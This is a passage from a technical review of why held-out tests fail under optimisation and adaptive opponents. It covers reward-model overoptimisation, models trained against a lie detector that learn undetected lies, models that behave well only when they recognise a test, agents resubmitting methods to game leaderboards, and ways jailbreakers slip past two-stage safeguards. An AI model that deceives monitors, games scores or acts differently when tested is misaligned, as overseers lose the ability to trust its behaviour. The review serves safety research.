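where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and K is the KL budget. While K is the smaller term, more optimisation helps. Once K exceeds log M, it doesn't, and only more data can raise the limit. Data raises it slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million increases √(log M) by about 10%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, for both best-of-n and a method that shifts the model's probabilities directly.

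### Training with a lie detector

A reward model is a proxy for general preferences, so a more direct test of the March 2025 argument is to train with a detector for one kind of misalignment and see whether that misalignment goes away. Cundy and Gleave (2025) did this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, with a detector that uses a language model's internal activity to classify whether an answer is a lie.

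The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicted information the model had been given. They trained the detector on 5% of the examples. For the rest, simulated labellers chose between the two answers. The labellers preferred the lie about 73% of the time if the detector missed it, but only 5% of the time if the detector caught it. The researchers then trained models on those choices, mainly a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters.

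Lies that the detector missed therefore earned the highest reward, and a model that maximised reward would learn to tell them. Three conditions determined whether the trained models did so.

The first was the share of lies the detector caught. The training used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes its own answers and training favours those with higher scores. Training with a detector that caught 95% of lies produced a model that lied in 8% of its answers, while training with one that caught 57% produced a model that lied in 93%. Deception rose abruptly, to above 85%, once the catch rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%.

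How much the model could explore also mattered. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs rather than the model's own attempts, kept deception below 25% at realistic catch rates. The rate was 15% with a detector that caught 82% of lies. Cundy and Gleave think a model that sees only one pair of answers per question has little chance to learn which lies go undetected.

The last condition was a KL penalty, which kept the model close to an honest starting point. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception in GRPO models close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 91% of lies, the penalty mattered much less.

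Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL. That seems to conflict with the result above, but stopping early is valuable if the starting model is honest and the optimum is not. Both studies are consistent with the view that a penalty limits how far a model can go towards exploiting a proxy but does not improve the proxy.

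These rates do not fully support either side of the debate. Training with the detector sometimes left the model less deceptive than the labels encouraged it to be, which contradicts the simple prediction that training on a detector is futile. But a moderately good detector combined with a lot of exploration produced a model that lied almost all the time, and the detector used in training hardly ever caught it. Passing that detector would therefore not be evidence that the model was honest.

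The thresholds probably won't carry over exactly to other settings. All the results come from one dataset with simulated labellers, and Llama had already had training that encouraged honesty. Deception generally rose when GRPO used a more accurate reward model. Detectors may work better on larger models, but those models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies a detector misses. Cundy and Gleave recommend a catch rate above 90%, limited exploration, a strong KL penalty and a second monitor kept out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

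### What OpenAI and Anthropic withhold

Many language models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it to look for misbehaviour that the answer alone would not reveal. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that it does not show the chain of thought to the graders that score its models during reinforcement learning. If graders rewarded reasoning that looked well-behaved, a model could learn to leave signs of misbehaviour out of its reasoning and still misbehave.

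Developers can easily let a signal they meant to withhold leak into training. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the independent AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines an OpenAI report which found that graders had seen chains of thought in some of the training of recent models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. A developer who relies on a withheld signal therefore has to check the training code for leaks, much as a benchmark organiser has to check for contamination.

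Anthropic's clearest recent example of withholding comes from a study of automated researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, so retries were cheap. The study used different evaluations for different purposes:

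| Evaluation | Use in the main study |
|---|---|
| Three to five safety benchmarks per fault | The agents saw the scores and tried to raise them |
| Three tests of general ability | Rejected methods that made the model less capable |
| One further safety benchmark per fault | Hidden from the agents, then used to choose among the leading methods |
| Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with the model | Played no part in choosing the method |

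Chen and colleagues point out that the hidden benchmark served as a validation set for choosing the method. But they chose from only the top three methods for each fault, so each choice revealed at most about 1.6 bits about the hidden items. They also found that the method with the highest score on the visible benchmarks, which was identified without using the hidden benchmark, beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every fault.

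The visible scores are less trustworthy. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent can't overfit a benchmark if it never sees the test items, but repeated scoring leaks information about those items, as competitors on public leaderboards have shown. The agents scored roughly 150 methods per fault on benchmarks with around 200 items each. Even if the agents had chosen all 150 methods before seeing any scores, the standard bound would allow one of the measured accuracies to be off by about 15 points. Chen and colleagues do acknowledge that the best of so many noisy scores will be too high.

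A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were attempts to resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. One resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the flagged attempts became a method that the study reported.

### Which test to withhold

Chen and colleagues also tested agents that could see only one benchmark. For hidden instructions, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on the visible benchmark. On two others it closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap, so the model got worse on one and barely improved on the other. The researchers conclude that the method had learned something specific to the visible benchmark.

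The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on a fourth benchmark, InjecAgent, which was the hidden benchmark for this fault in the main study. If InjecAgent had been their only hidden test, the researchers would have seen nearly equal gains on the visible and hidden tests and concluded that the method generalised well. The same narrow change apparently raised scores on both benchmarks.

Three teams of agents worked on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request, and each team could see a different benchmark. All three raised their scores on their own benchmarks, but the average change on the benchmarks each team had not seen was close to zero. Many methods raised scores by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. On one benchmark, methods that a separate check rejected for excessive refusals closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the methods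 it accepted. A single withheld test of harmless requests was enough to expose this shortcut, which another set of harmful requests would not have revealed.

In the held-out Petri audit, most of the improvement had appeared by the middle of the leaderboard. Audit scores are better when lower. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method in the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7, and the difference between the last two is well within the margin of error. For hidden instructions, the untrained model scored 8.7, a middling method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. This pattern resembles the flattening part of Gao's curves, but the researchers audited only four methods for each of the two faults. They say that the small models may have had little room left to improve, or that returns may have been steady but slow.

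The main study used the Petri audit as a held-out test, but in the last experiment the Petri score was the target. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, trying more than 50 approaches in about 60 hours. The best approach closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Because Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, the 65% is weaker evidence of general improvement than the Petri results in the main study.

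A more direct test of how much a withheld detector can be trusted would be to train against one of several detectors and measure how well the others still find the remaining misbehaviour. If the others also get worse, withholding them gives little protection.

### Models that recognise a test

The discussion so far assumes that a misaligned model behaves the same way in a test as elsewhere. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during the test. Keeping the test items secret doesn't prevent this, because the model only needs to recognise the kind of situation typical of a test, such as an implausible story or a conversation with repeated chances to misbehave.

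Bayes' rule shows how quickly this weakens a test. Suppose a share r of misaligned models recognise the test and always pass it, while the others still pass 10% of the time, as in the first example. The pass rate for misaligned models becomes r + 0.1(1 − r), and the rate for aligned models doesn't change.

| Misaligned models that recognise the test | Misaligned models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
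|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 20% | 28% | 34% | 26% |
| 50% | 55% | 59% | 15% |
| 90% | 91% | 91% | 10% |

In the third column, more models pass as recognition spreads. Developers could mistake this for progress in alignment, even though the base rate stays at 10%.

Training on a test can make a model more likely to recognise it, because the training rewards good behaviour in situations with the test's style. "Behave well when the conversation looks like an audit" is a shortcut, like "look for grass", and new audits in the same style won't reveal it. Selection doesn't teach a model this rule, but it favours any model that has learned it elsewhere, for instance from descriptions of alignment tests on the web.

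In the Opus 4.8 experiment, where Petri was the target, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the awareness measure another filter that candidates have to pass. If the measure relies on the model mentioning the test in its reasoning, choosing among many candidates could favour models that recognise the test but don't mention it. The researchers list as future work a way to turn examples of a new fault into a realistic evaluation that the model would find hard to recognise as a test.

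Real use is the only setting where a model has no test to recognise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The model may have recognised those evaluations as tests, but they may also have contained no situation where the failures would occur. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations and improve the model's alignment, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. The drawback of monitoring real use is that it finds failures only after they have happened.

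## Spam, malware and fake-media filters facing opponents who adapt

Developers of filters for spam, malware and fake videos usually measure a filter's miss rate, the share of bad items it lets through, on a held-out sample of past items. That rate is an average over what opponents sent before the filter existed. Once the filter is in use, opponents look for items it misses and send more of them.

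### What a 1% miss rate means after 100 attempts

The filter in the earlier example misses 1% of malicious files. With 100 independent attempts, an opponent's chance of getting at least one file through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the figure. Similar attempts tend to succeed or fail together, and this lowers it. For example, one opponent in ten might have a kind of file that gets through 10% of the time, while the other nine have files that never get through. The average miss rate is still 1%, but a randomly chosen opponent has only about a 10% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

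An opponent who learns from failures is more likely to get a file past the filter. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.8%. If the opponent then sends a million copies of the file that worked, the filter will have missed nearly everything this opponent sent, although its miss rate on the old test will still be 1%.

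A single miss matters more for malware than for spam. One malicious file may be enough for an attacker to break into a company, whereas a spammer needs to deliver many messages to make money, so the main danger with spam is that the spammer can repeat a success.

### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter spam but not other people's legitimate mail. Each alteration loses the adversary points, so the adversary looks for the set of alterations that gets a message through with the smallest loss, and makes none if that loss exceeds the value of a delivered message. The classifier gains points for correct decisions and loses them for mistakes, with the largest penalty for blocking legitimate mail.

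Their starting point was naive Bayes, the standard spam filter at the time. It learns how much more common each word is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the evidence from all the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is high enough. Dalvi and colleagues built a second version that also considers what the adversary might have done. If x′ is the message that arrives, and A(x) is what the adversary would turn an original spam message x into, then

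P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

Suppose a combination of words appears in 0.1% of legitimate mail and 0.001% of unaltered spam. The plain filter treats it as strong evidence that a message is legitimate. But if the adversary would alter spam so that 2% of it contains this combination, the combination would be about 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, so the second filter treats it as evidence of spam.

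The researchers tested both filters on mail from a linguistics mailing list, which included 481 spam messages. The plain filter missed 94 of them unaltered, but it missed all 481 when the simulated adversary could make up to 20 changes to each message. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail. With a different set of permitted changes, the plain filter missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

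The aware filter had a big advantage because it was built with knowledge of the adversary's costs and strategy, while the adversary assumed it was facing the plain filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep responding to each other, the filter's results kept alternating between two levels. Each new filter recognised the latest disguise but no longer recognised the previous one, so the adversary could return to the earlier disguise.

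Adaptation by opponents differs from ordinary drift, where inputs change over time for reasons unrelated to the filter. To imitate drift, Dalvi and colleagues trained both filters on the mailing list and tested them on a different collection of 1,431 emails. The filters did only marginally worse than when they were trained on that collection itself, whereas deliberate changes made the plain filter useless.

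### The more accurate filter was easier to defeat

A year later, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which chooses its word weights directly to separate spam from legitimate mail. They trained both on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that different users received in the first eight days of May.

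They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a rate that looks high partly because users had mislabelled some of the blocked mail. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, so a developer going by the held-out score would have chosen it.

Lowd and Meek then simulated spammers who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. The stronger attack used more test messages than the weaker one. The table shows how much less spam the filters blocked under each attack, before and after retraining on examples of the same attack.

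| Filter and attack | Reduction before retraining | Reduction after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, weaker attack | 62.5% | None |
| Naive Bayes, stronger attack | 87.2% | None |
| Maximum entropy, weaker attack | 99.8% | None |
| Maximum entropy, stronger attack | 99.9% | 0.15% |

The maximum entropy filter was easier to defeat because it gave some words much more weight than naive Bayes did. When the researchers trained it to use smaller weights, spammers had to make 60% to 100% more changes per message, though naive Bayes was still harder to defeat. Reducing the weights further might have helped, but it would have made the filter less accurate on ordinary mail. A developer who looked only at the held-out score would have seen the loss of accuracy but not the added resistance to spammers.

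The filters recovered impressively after retraining, but they were tested only on the attack they had just learned from, and the simulated spammers had no chance to search for new weaknesses. Lowd and Meek also used test data to decide how much weight to give the attack examples, which may have slightly inflated the results. They assume, and hope, that developers can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find a new way past it.

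### Testing malware detectors in date order

Malware detectors face both drift and deliberate adaptation, and a random split between training and test data can hide the effects of both. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured this with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They used the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of malware that a detector catches) with precision (the share of its alarms that are correct):

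F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two published malware detectors, DREBIN and MamaDroid, scored 0.91 and 0.83 on random splits. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

Random splits inflate the score because malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split is likely to put at least one member of each family in the training set, and training on one member makes the others easier to recognise. In real use, new families appear after training, so the detector has no examples of them.

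The share of malware in the test also affects the F1 score. MamaDroid's developers reported an F1 of up to 0.99 from a test where 86% of the apps were malicious. For example, a detector that catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps would have an F1 of 0.71 if 100 of 1,000 apps were malicious, with 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones. If 900 were malicious, the same detector would have an F1 of 0.89, with 720 correct alarms and 5 false ones.

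Removing these distortions changed which detector looked best. MamaDroid had the highest published score but did worst when tested in date order. A deep-learning detector did about as well as DREBIN on random splits, but in date order it averaged 0.64 over the two test years, compared with DREBIN's 0.58.

That lead did not last in a longer test. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps, training the detectors on those from 2014 and testing them on those from the next four years. DREBIN's score fell from 0.85 on random splits to 0.47 when the apps were split by date, and the deep-learning detector's fell from 0.84 to 0.36. Kan and colleagues found weaker drift in Windows programs and PDF files, so losses this large shouldn't be assumed for other kinds of malware.

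Neither study separates drift from adaptation. Android itself changed during those years, and malware writers were also trying to avoid detection. Pendlebury and colleagues describe inputs designed to fool a detector as an artificial worst case of drift. A time-ordered test can't fully measure that worst case because it uses old malware, whose writers may have been adapting to the detectors of the time but were not adapting to the one being tested.

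### Malware that every scanner missed at first

A better test of evasion would use files that had got past working filters. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) includes such a set, drawn from VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through about 70 antivirus products. The researchers collected more than 3.2 million files over 64 weeks, using the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for the ordinary test. They also set aside 6,315 malicious files that no product had detected at first. At least 30 days later, enough products detected these files for the researchers to label them as malicious.

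The table gives two scores for a standard classifier. ROC AUC is the probability that it scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. PR AUC summarises what share of its alarms are correct as it catches more of the malware, and guessing gives the share of malicious files in the test. The table also includes results on 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were missing from the training data. All three tests used the same 303,000 harmless files.

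| Malicious files in the test | Malicious share | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, last 12 weeks | 50% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| New families | 0.9% | Not reported | 0.899 |
| Initially undetected | 2% | 0.954 | 0.572 |

The fall in PR AUC from 0.997 to 0.572 exaggerates the difference between the ordinary and undetected files, because precision tends to fall when malware is rarer. Joyce and colleagues consider ROC AUC misleading here because the two classes are so unequal in size. ROC AUC is a poor guide to how many alarms would be false but useful for comparing the two sets, because it doesn't depend on the share of malicious files. The chance of ranking a malicious file below a harmless one rose about 15-fold, from 0.3% to 4.6%.

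The undetected files, which had got past other scanners, were harder for this classifier than files from families that were new to it. Its PR AUC was much higher on the new families, even though they made up an even smaller share of their test than the undetected files did. Age is also unlikely to be the main problem with the undetected files, since they came from all 64 weeks, including those that supplied the training data.

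This doesn't prove that malware writers designed all 6,315 files to evade scanners. Choosing files that 70 products missed will produce a difficult set even if some got through by chance. The set also leaves out malware that the products still hadn't recognised when Joyce and colleagues labelled the files. A malicious file that no product ever flagged could even have ended up among the harmless ones.

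### Deepfakes in circulation

Detectors of AI-generated media can score almost perfectly on an old benchmark and be nearly useless on current fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024, both real and fake. Most came from social media and the users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service. The collection covers 88 websites and 52 languages.

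The open-source detectors had ROC AUCs close to 1 on the datasets their developers had used. On the new collection, the AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, and the best detector reached 0.58. Guessing gives 0.5, so a detector that loses half of a near-perfect AUC can no longer tell real from fake much better than chance.

Most of this loss could be ordinary drift. Many older benchmarks used outdated methods of making fakes, and earlier audio collections covered at most two languages. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have learned shortcuts from academic datasets. The results don't show that the people who made these fakes were trying to fool these detectors, and opponents who did try might fool them even more often. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites another benchmark in which simple alterations defeated most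 open-source detectors.

The collection was also harder than an average day's posts, because people often submitted an item when they couldn't tell whether it was real. The results are therefore more relevant to a journalist who consults a detector about a suspicious video, and don't show how often detectors would be wrong across a whole social network.

Commercial detectors and retrained open-source ones did better. The researchers retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%, but both parts came from 2024, so their gains may not last as methods of making fakes change. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. Chandra and colleagues argue that 90% should be possible, because their labellers disagreed on less than 10% of the items they checked twice.

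The audio results may favour the commercial detectors, because their outputs were used to label some of the recordings. When the labellers couldn't trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake.

### Safeguards for language models

Developers also use filters to stop language models from helping with dangerous requests. Opponents try to get past these filters with jailbreaks. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most questions. If an opponent needs ten answers for a harmful project and has an independent 50% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.1%. A universal jailbreak that works on 95% of questions raises that chance to about 60%.

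*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study by Anthropic, tested filters against universal jailbreaks in thousands of hours of red teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. A jailbroken model may give only part of an answer, so developers need a rule for what counts as a success. The study's grading instructions list the topics a full answer should cover and set a minimum number that an answer must address.

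The measured success rate depends on that minimum. An answer that covers six of ten topics counts as a breach if the minimum is five but not if it is seven. The grader also considers technical depth and whether the answer offers practical steps. The grade is still a proxy for danger, because an answer can cover the expected topics but contain a mistake that would make the instructions fail.

Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) describe a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They developed several kinds of filter, including probes, which read a model's internal activity, and exchange classifiers, which judge a prompt and its answer together. HackerOne, a company that organises security testing by outsiders, supported the red teaming. The British and American government AI institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, also tested various versions.

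Red-teamers can respond to what they learn, so their results are closer to real use than a score on a fixed set of prompts. But a run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate could be as high as 1%, since 300 straight failures would happen about 5% of the time at that rate. An opponent with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at the same rate. To be similarly confident that this opponent's chance is below 1%, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

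Real attempts vary in skill and build on one another, so the number of attempts or hours can't be converted directly into a success rate. If developers fix the weaknesses that testers find and then repeat the same attacks, those attacks have become training or validation data. A team that had no part in the earlier rounds would provide a better estimate.

A safeguard can also be too strict, and even a low rate of false refusals can affect many people. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would block 95 dangerous conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless conversations, more than 99% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. Developers therefore need to measure false refusals on ordinary traffic, and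 Cunningham and colleagues monitored their classifiers in real use.

Two-stage classifiers can reduce the computing needed for screening. Suppose a thorough check takes 40% as much computing as writing the answer. Running it on every conversation adds 40% to the computing used. If a quick check that takes 2% runs first and sends only 5% of conversations to the thorough one, the increase is 2% + 5% × 40%, or 4%.

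The saving can weaken the protection, though, if the filter blocks a conversation only when both checks flag it. Two checks that each independently catch 95% of dangerous conversations would then together catch only about 90%. An opponent could get through by fooling the quick check alone, so red-teamers should attack the whole system and not just its strongest part.

### Retraining, secrecy and limits on attempts

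Retraining counters both drift and adaptation, but somebody has to label the new examples. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained the Android detectors every month on the apps each detector classified with the least confidence. The table shows the average F1 over two years.

| Apps labelled over two years | DREBIN | MamaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 0.78 | 0.62 |
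| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave DREBIN more than half the benefit of labelling them all. The researchers cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 items a day by hand. At that rate, 709 apps would take about nine days, and all 71,988 would take 900 days, longer than the two years of the test. Even with every app labelled, DREBIN scored below the 0.91 it had reached on random splits.

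Keeping the filter secret can slow an opponent's search. Dalvi's model assumes that the adversary knows the filter completely, which Lowd and Meek call unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. But they also give efficient algorithms for learning enough about some simple filters to attack them. Secrecy protects even less against weaknesses that filters share. The undetected files in EMBER2024 had got past other products, and they were also hard to detect for a classifier that the attackers had presumably never seen.

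Each decision also reveals something about the filter. The organiser of a leaderboard can round or withhold scores, but a spam filter has to deliver or block each message, and the sender may be able to find out which it did. Deliberate random errors would make each decision less informative, but they would also misdirect real mail, and a spammer could average them out by sending more test messages.

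Limiting the number of tests an attacker can run is more promising. In Lowd and Meek's spam study, the number of changes a spammer needed to get half the blocked messages through depended heavily on how many test messages the spammer could send first.

| Test messages sent | Changes per message, naive Bayes | Changes per message, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
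| About 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

A limit on test messages therefore makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them, since the attack in the first row needs no test messages. Whether the extra effort deters spammers depends on what they stand to gain. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million messages delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. As on leaderboards, an opponent can also get around a per-account limit by using many accounts.

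Limits on testing and regular retraining work better together. Suppose an opponent needs 100 tests to find a weakness and can run 50 a day, while the developers retrain the filter weekly. The opponent finds a weakness after two days and can use it for the other five. With a limit of 10 tests a day, the search takes ten days, so the developers retrain the filter before the search is finished. Daily retraining would have the same effect without the limit, but only if each update forces the opponent to start again. In Dalvi's repeated game, the updates didn't force the opponent to start again, because the filter learned only from the latest round of mail. Keeping examples of old attacks in the training data should make those attacks harder to reuse.

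## Training image classifiers against worst-case inputs

Attackers trying to get past a spam or malware filter can change almost anything about what they send. Researchers who study image classifiers usually set a narrower limit. For example, they may let an attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. Because the limit is precise, they can train a classifier against the worst change it allows, then test on held-out pictures whether the training worked.

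### Ordinary and robust error

Let x be a picture, y its correct label and L(f(x), y) the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier f is about it. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If S is the set of permitted changes, then

ordinary error = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

robust error = E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over every δ in S

E is the average over the distribution the pictures come from, so with this simple loss the ordinary error is the population error. The robust error is also an average over pictures, but it uses the worst permitted change to each one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines it for the simple loss as the probability that a picture has at least one permitted change that leads to a wrong answer. Even if only one permitted change in a billion fools the classifier, the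 picture counts as an error. Robust accuracy is 100% minus this error.

Developers can estimate a classifier's ordinary error by testing it on held-out pictures, but nobody can test it on every permitted variation of them. A picture in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 values. Even if each value could only rise by 8, fall by 8 or stay the same, the number of possible changes to one picture would have 1,466 digits.

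### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for inputs with tiny changes chosen to cause errors. They started with a picture that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. For every network and picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of examples, AlexNet classified every altered picture as an ostrich.

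They also tested small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two of these networks had test errors of about 1.5% and 1.6%, so an ordinary held-out test did not reveal a problem. But changes chosen to cause errors, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was 51%.

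Adversarial examples made for one network often fooled others. Those made for a network with 200 units per layer fooled a network with 100 units 20.3% of the time, while somewhat larger random noise never did. Some also fooled networks trained on different images of digits, so they can't all be accidents of one training run.

### Many weak clues and one strong one

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples mainly to their linearity. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results, so many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output.

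Suppose a classifier has to separate class +1 from class −1 using 101 numbers. The first number is always +1 or −1 and matches the class 90% of the time. Each of the other 100 averages 0.3 in class +1 and −0.3 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. Each is a weak clue alone, but for class +1 their sum averages 30 with a standard deviation of 10, so its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time.

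Suppose an opponent can change every number by up to 0.5. Lowering all 100 weak clues by 0.5 for an item in class +1 reduces their average sum from 30 to −20, so the sum has the right sign only 2.3% of the time. If each clue instead moves up or down by 0.5 at random, most of the changes cancel out.

| Classifier | No change | Random changes | Worst changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the sum of the weak clues | 99.9% | 99.6% | 2.3% |
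| Sign of the first number | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A builder using an ordinary held-out test would choose the classifier in the first row, however many items the test had. To choose the other one, the builder has to count errors caused by the opponent's changes to the inputs.

The worst change is easy to calculate for a linear classifier. If the weights are w and the limit on each change is ε, it lowers the score for the correct class by ε × Σ|wᵢ|. With a weight of 1, each weak clue adds 0.3 to that score on average but lets the opponent subtract 0.5, so the most robust linear classifier gives it no weight. The first number is still worth using because it adds 0.8 on average, which is more than the same 0.5 the opponent can subtract.

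### Adversarial training

There is no such simple formula for a neural network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the task as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The inner part looks for the most harmful change to each picture, and the outer part looks for the parameters that make this harm as small as possible. Adversarial training alternates between the two. For each batch of pictures, it does the following:

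1. Start with a random permitted change to each picture.
2. Calculate how each pixel value affects the loss, and move every value a small step in the direction that raises it.
3. If a value has moved beyond the limit, put it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed pictures.

Steps 1 to 4 make up an attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per picture on CIFAR-10, so each training update took about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

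Projected gradient descent (PGD) might miss the change to a picture that raises the loss most. To check, the researchers ran it from 100,000 random starting points on a few pictures, and the final losses were all close together. This makes it less likely that a similar search would find a much higher loss, but it doesn't rule that out.

The table shows the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST and 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10.

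| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with about as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on unchanged pictures. Adversarial training reduced this by about 8 points. Network size also affected the results, since some small networks trained against PGD learned only to give the same answer for every picture.

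The attack used in training also has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a one-step attack with a large limit on the size of its changes, the networks overfitted to those changes. They did badly on unchanged pictures and had no resistance to PGD.

### Robustness can overfit

Adversarial training can also overfit to the training pictures. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that classified its training pictures almost perfectly even under attack, but was right on 47% of test pictures under attack, a gap of about 50 points. The gap on MNIST was small.

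They suggested that robustness simply needs more data, and proved this for a simple kind of data. Each item has d numbers, whose averages are typically about 1 in size and have opposite signs in the two classes. The noise in each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). One labelled item is enough to learn a classifier with an ordinary error of at most 1%. For the same robust error, the number of items has to grow roughly as

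n ∝ ε²√d

Suppose the classifier's weights are the average of n training items, with the signs of the items from class −1 reversed. Each weight then contains noise of about d^(1/4)/√n. This noise mostly cancels out on an ordinary item, but an opponent can exploit it in every weight at once, because the noise increases Σ|wᵢ|. To prevent this, the noise must be small compared with 1/ε, so n must be of order ε²√d.

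No other learning method can do much better on this data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d training items, any method has a robust error of nearly 50%. For a fixed ε, images with 100 times as many pixels would therefore need about ten times as many training items.

Real pictures don't follow this model, and the result depends on the kind of data. If every number in the input is either +1 or −1, a classifier can remove any small change by rounding each number to the nearer of the two. One training item is then enough for robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. MNIST images are mostly black and white, which may be why robustness is easier to achieve on them.

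Training for too long also causes overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust test error fell and then rose, while robust training error kept falling. In ordinary training, test error usually keeps improving or levels off. The table gives their results for pixel limits of 8 out of 255, or 4 for ImageNet. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

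| Dataset | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
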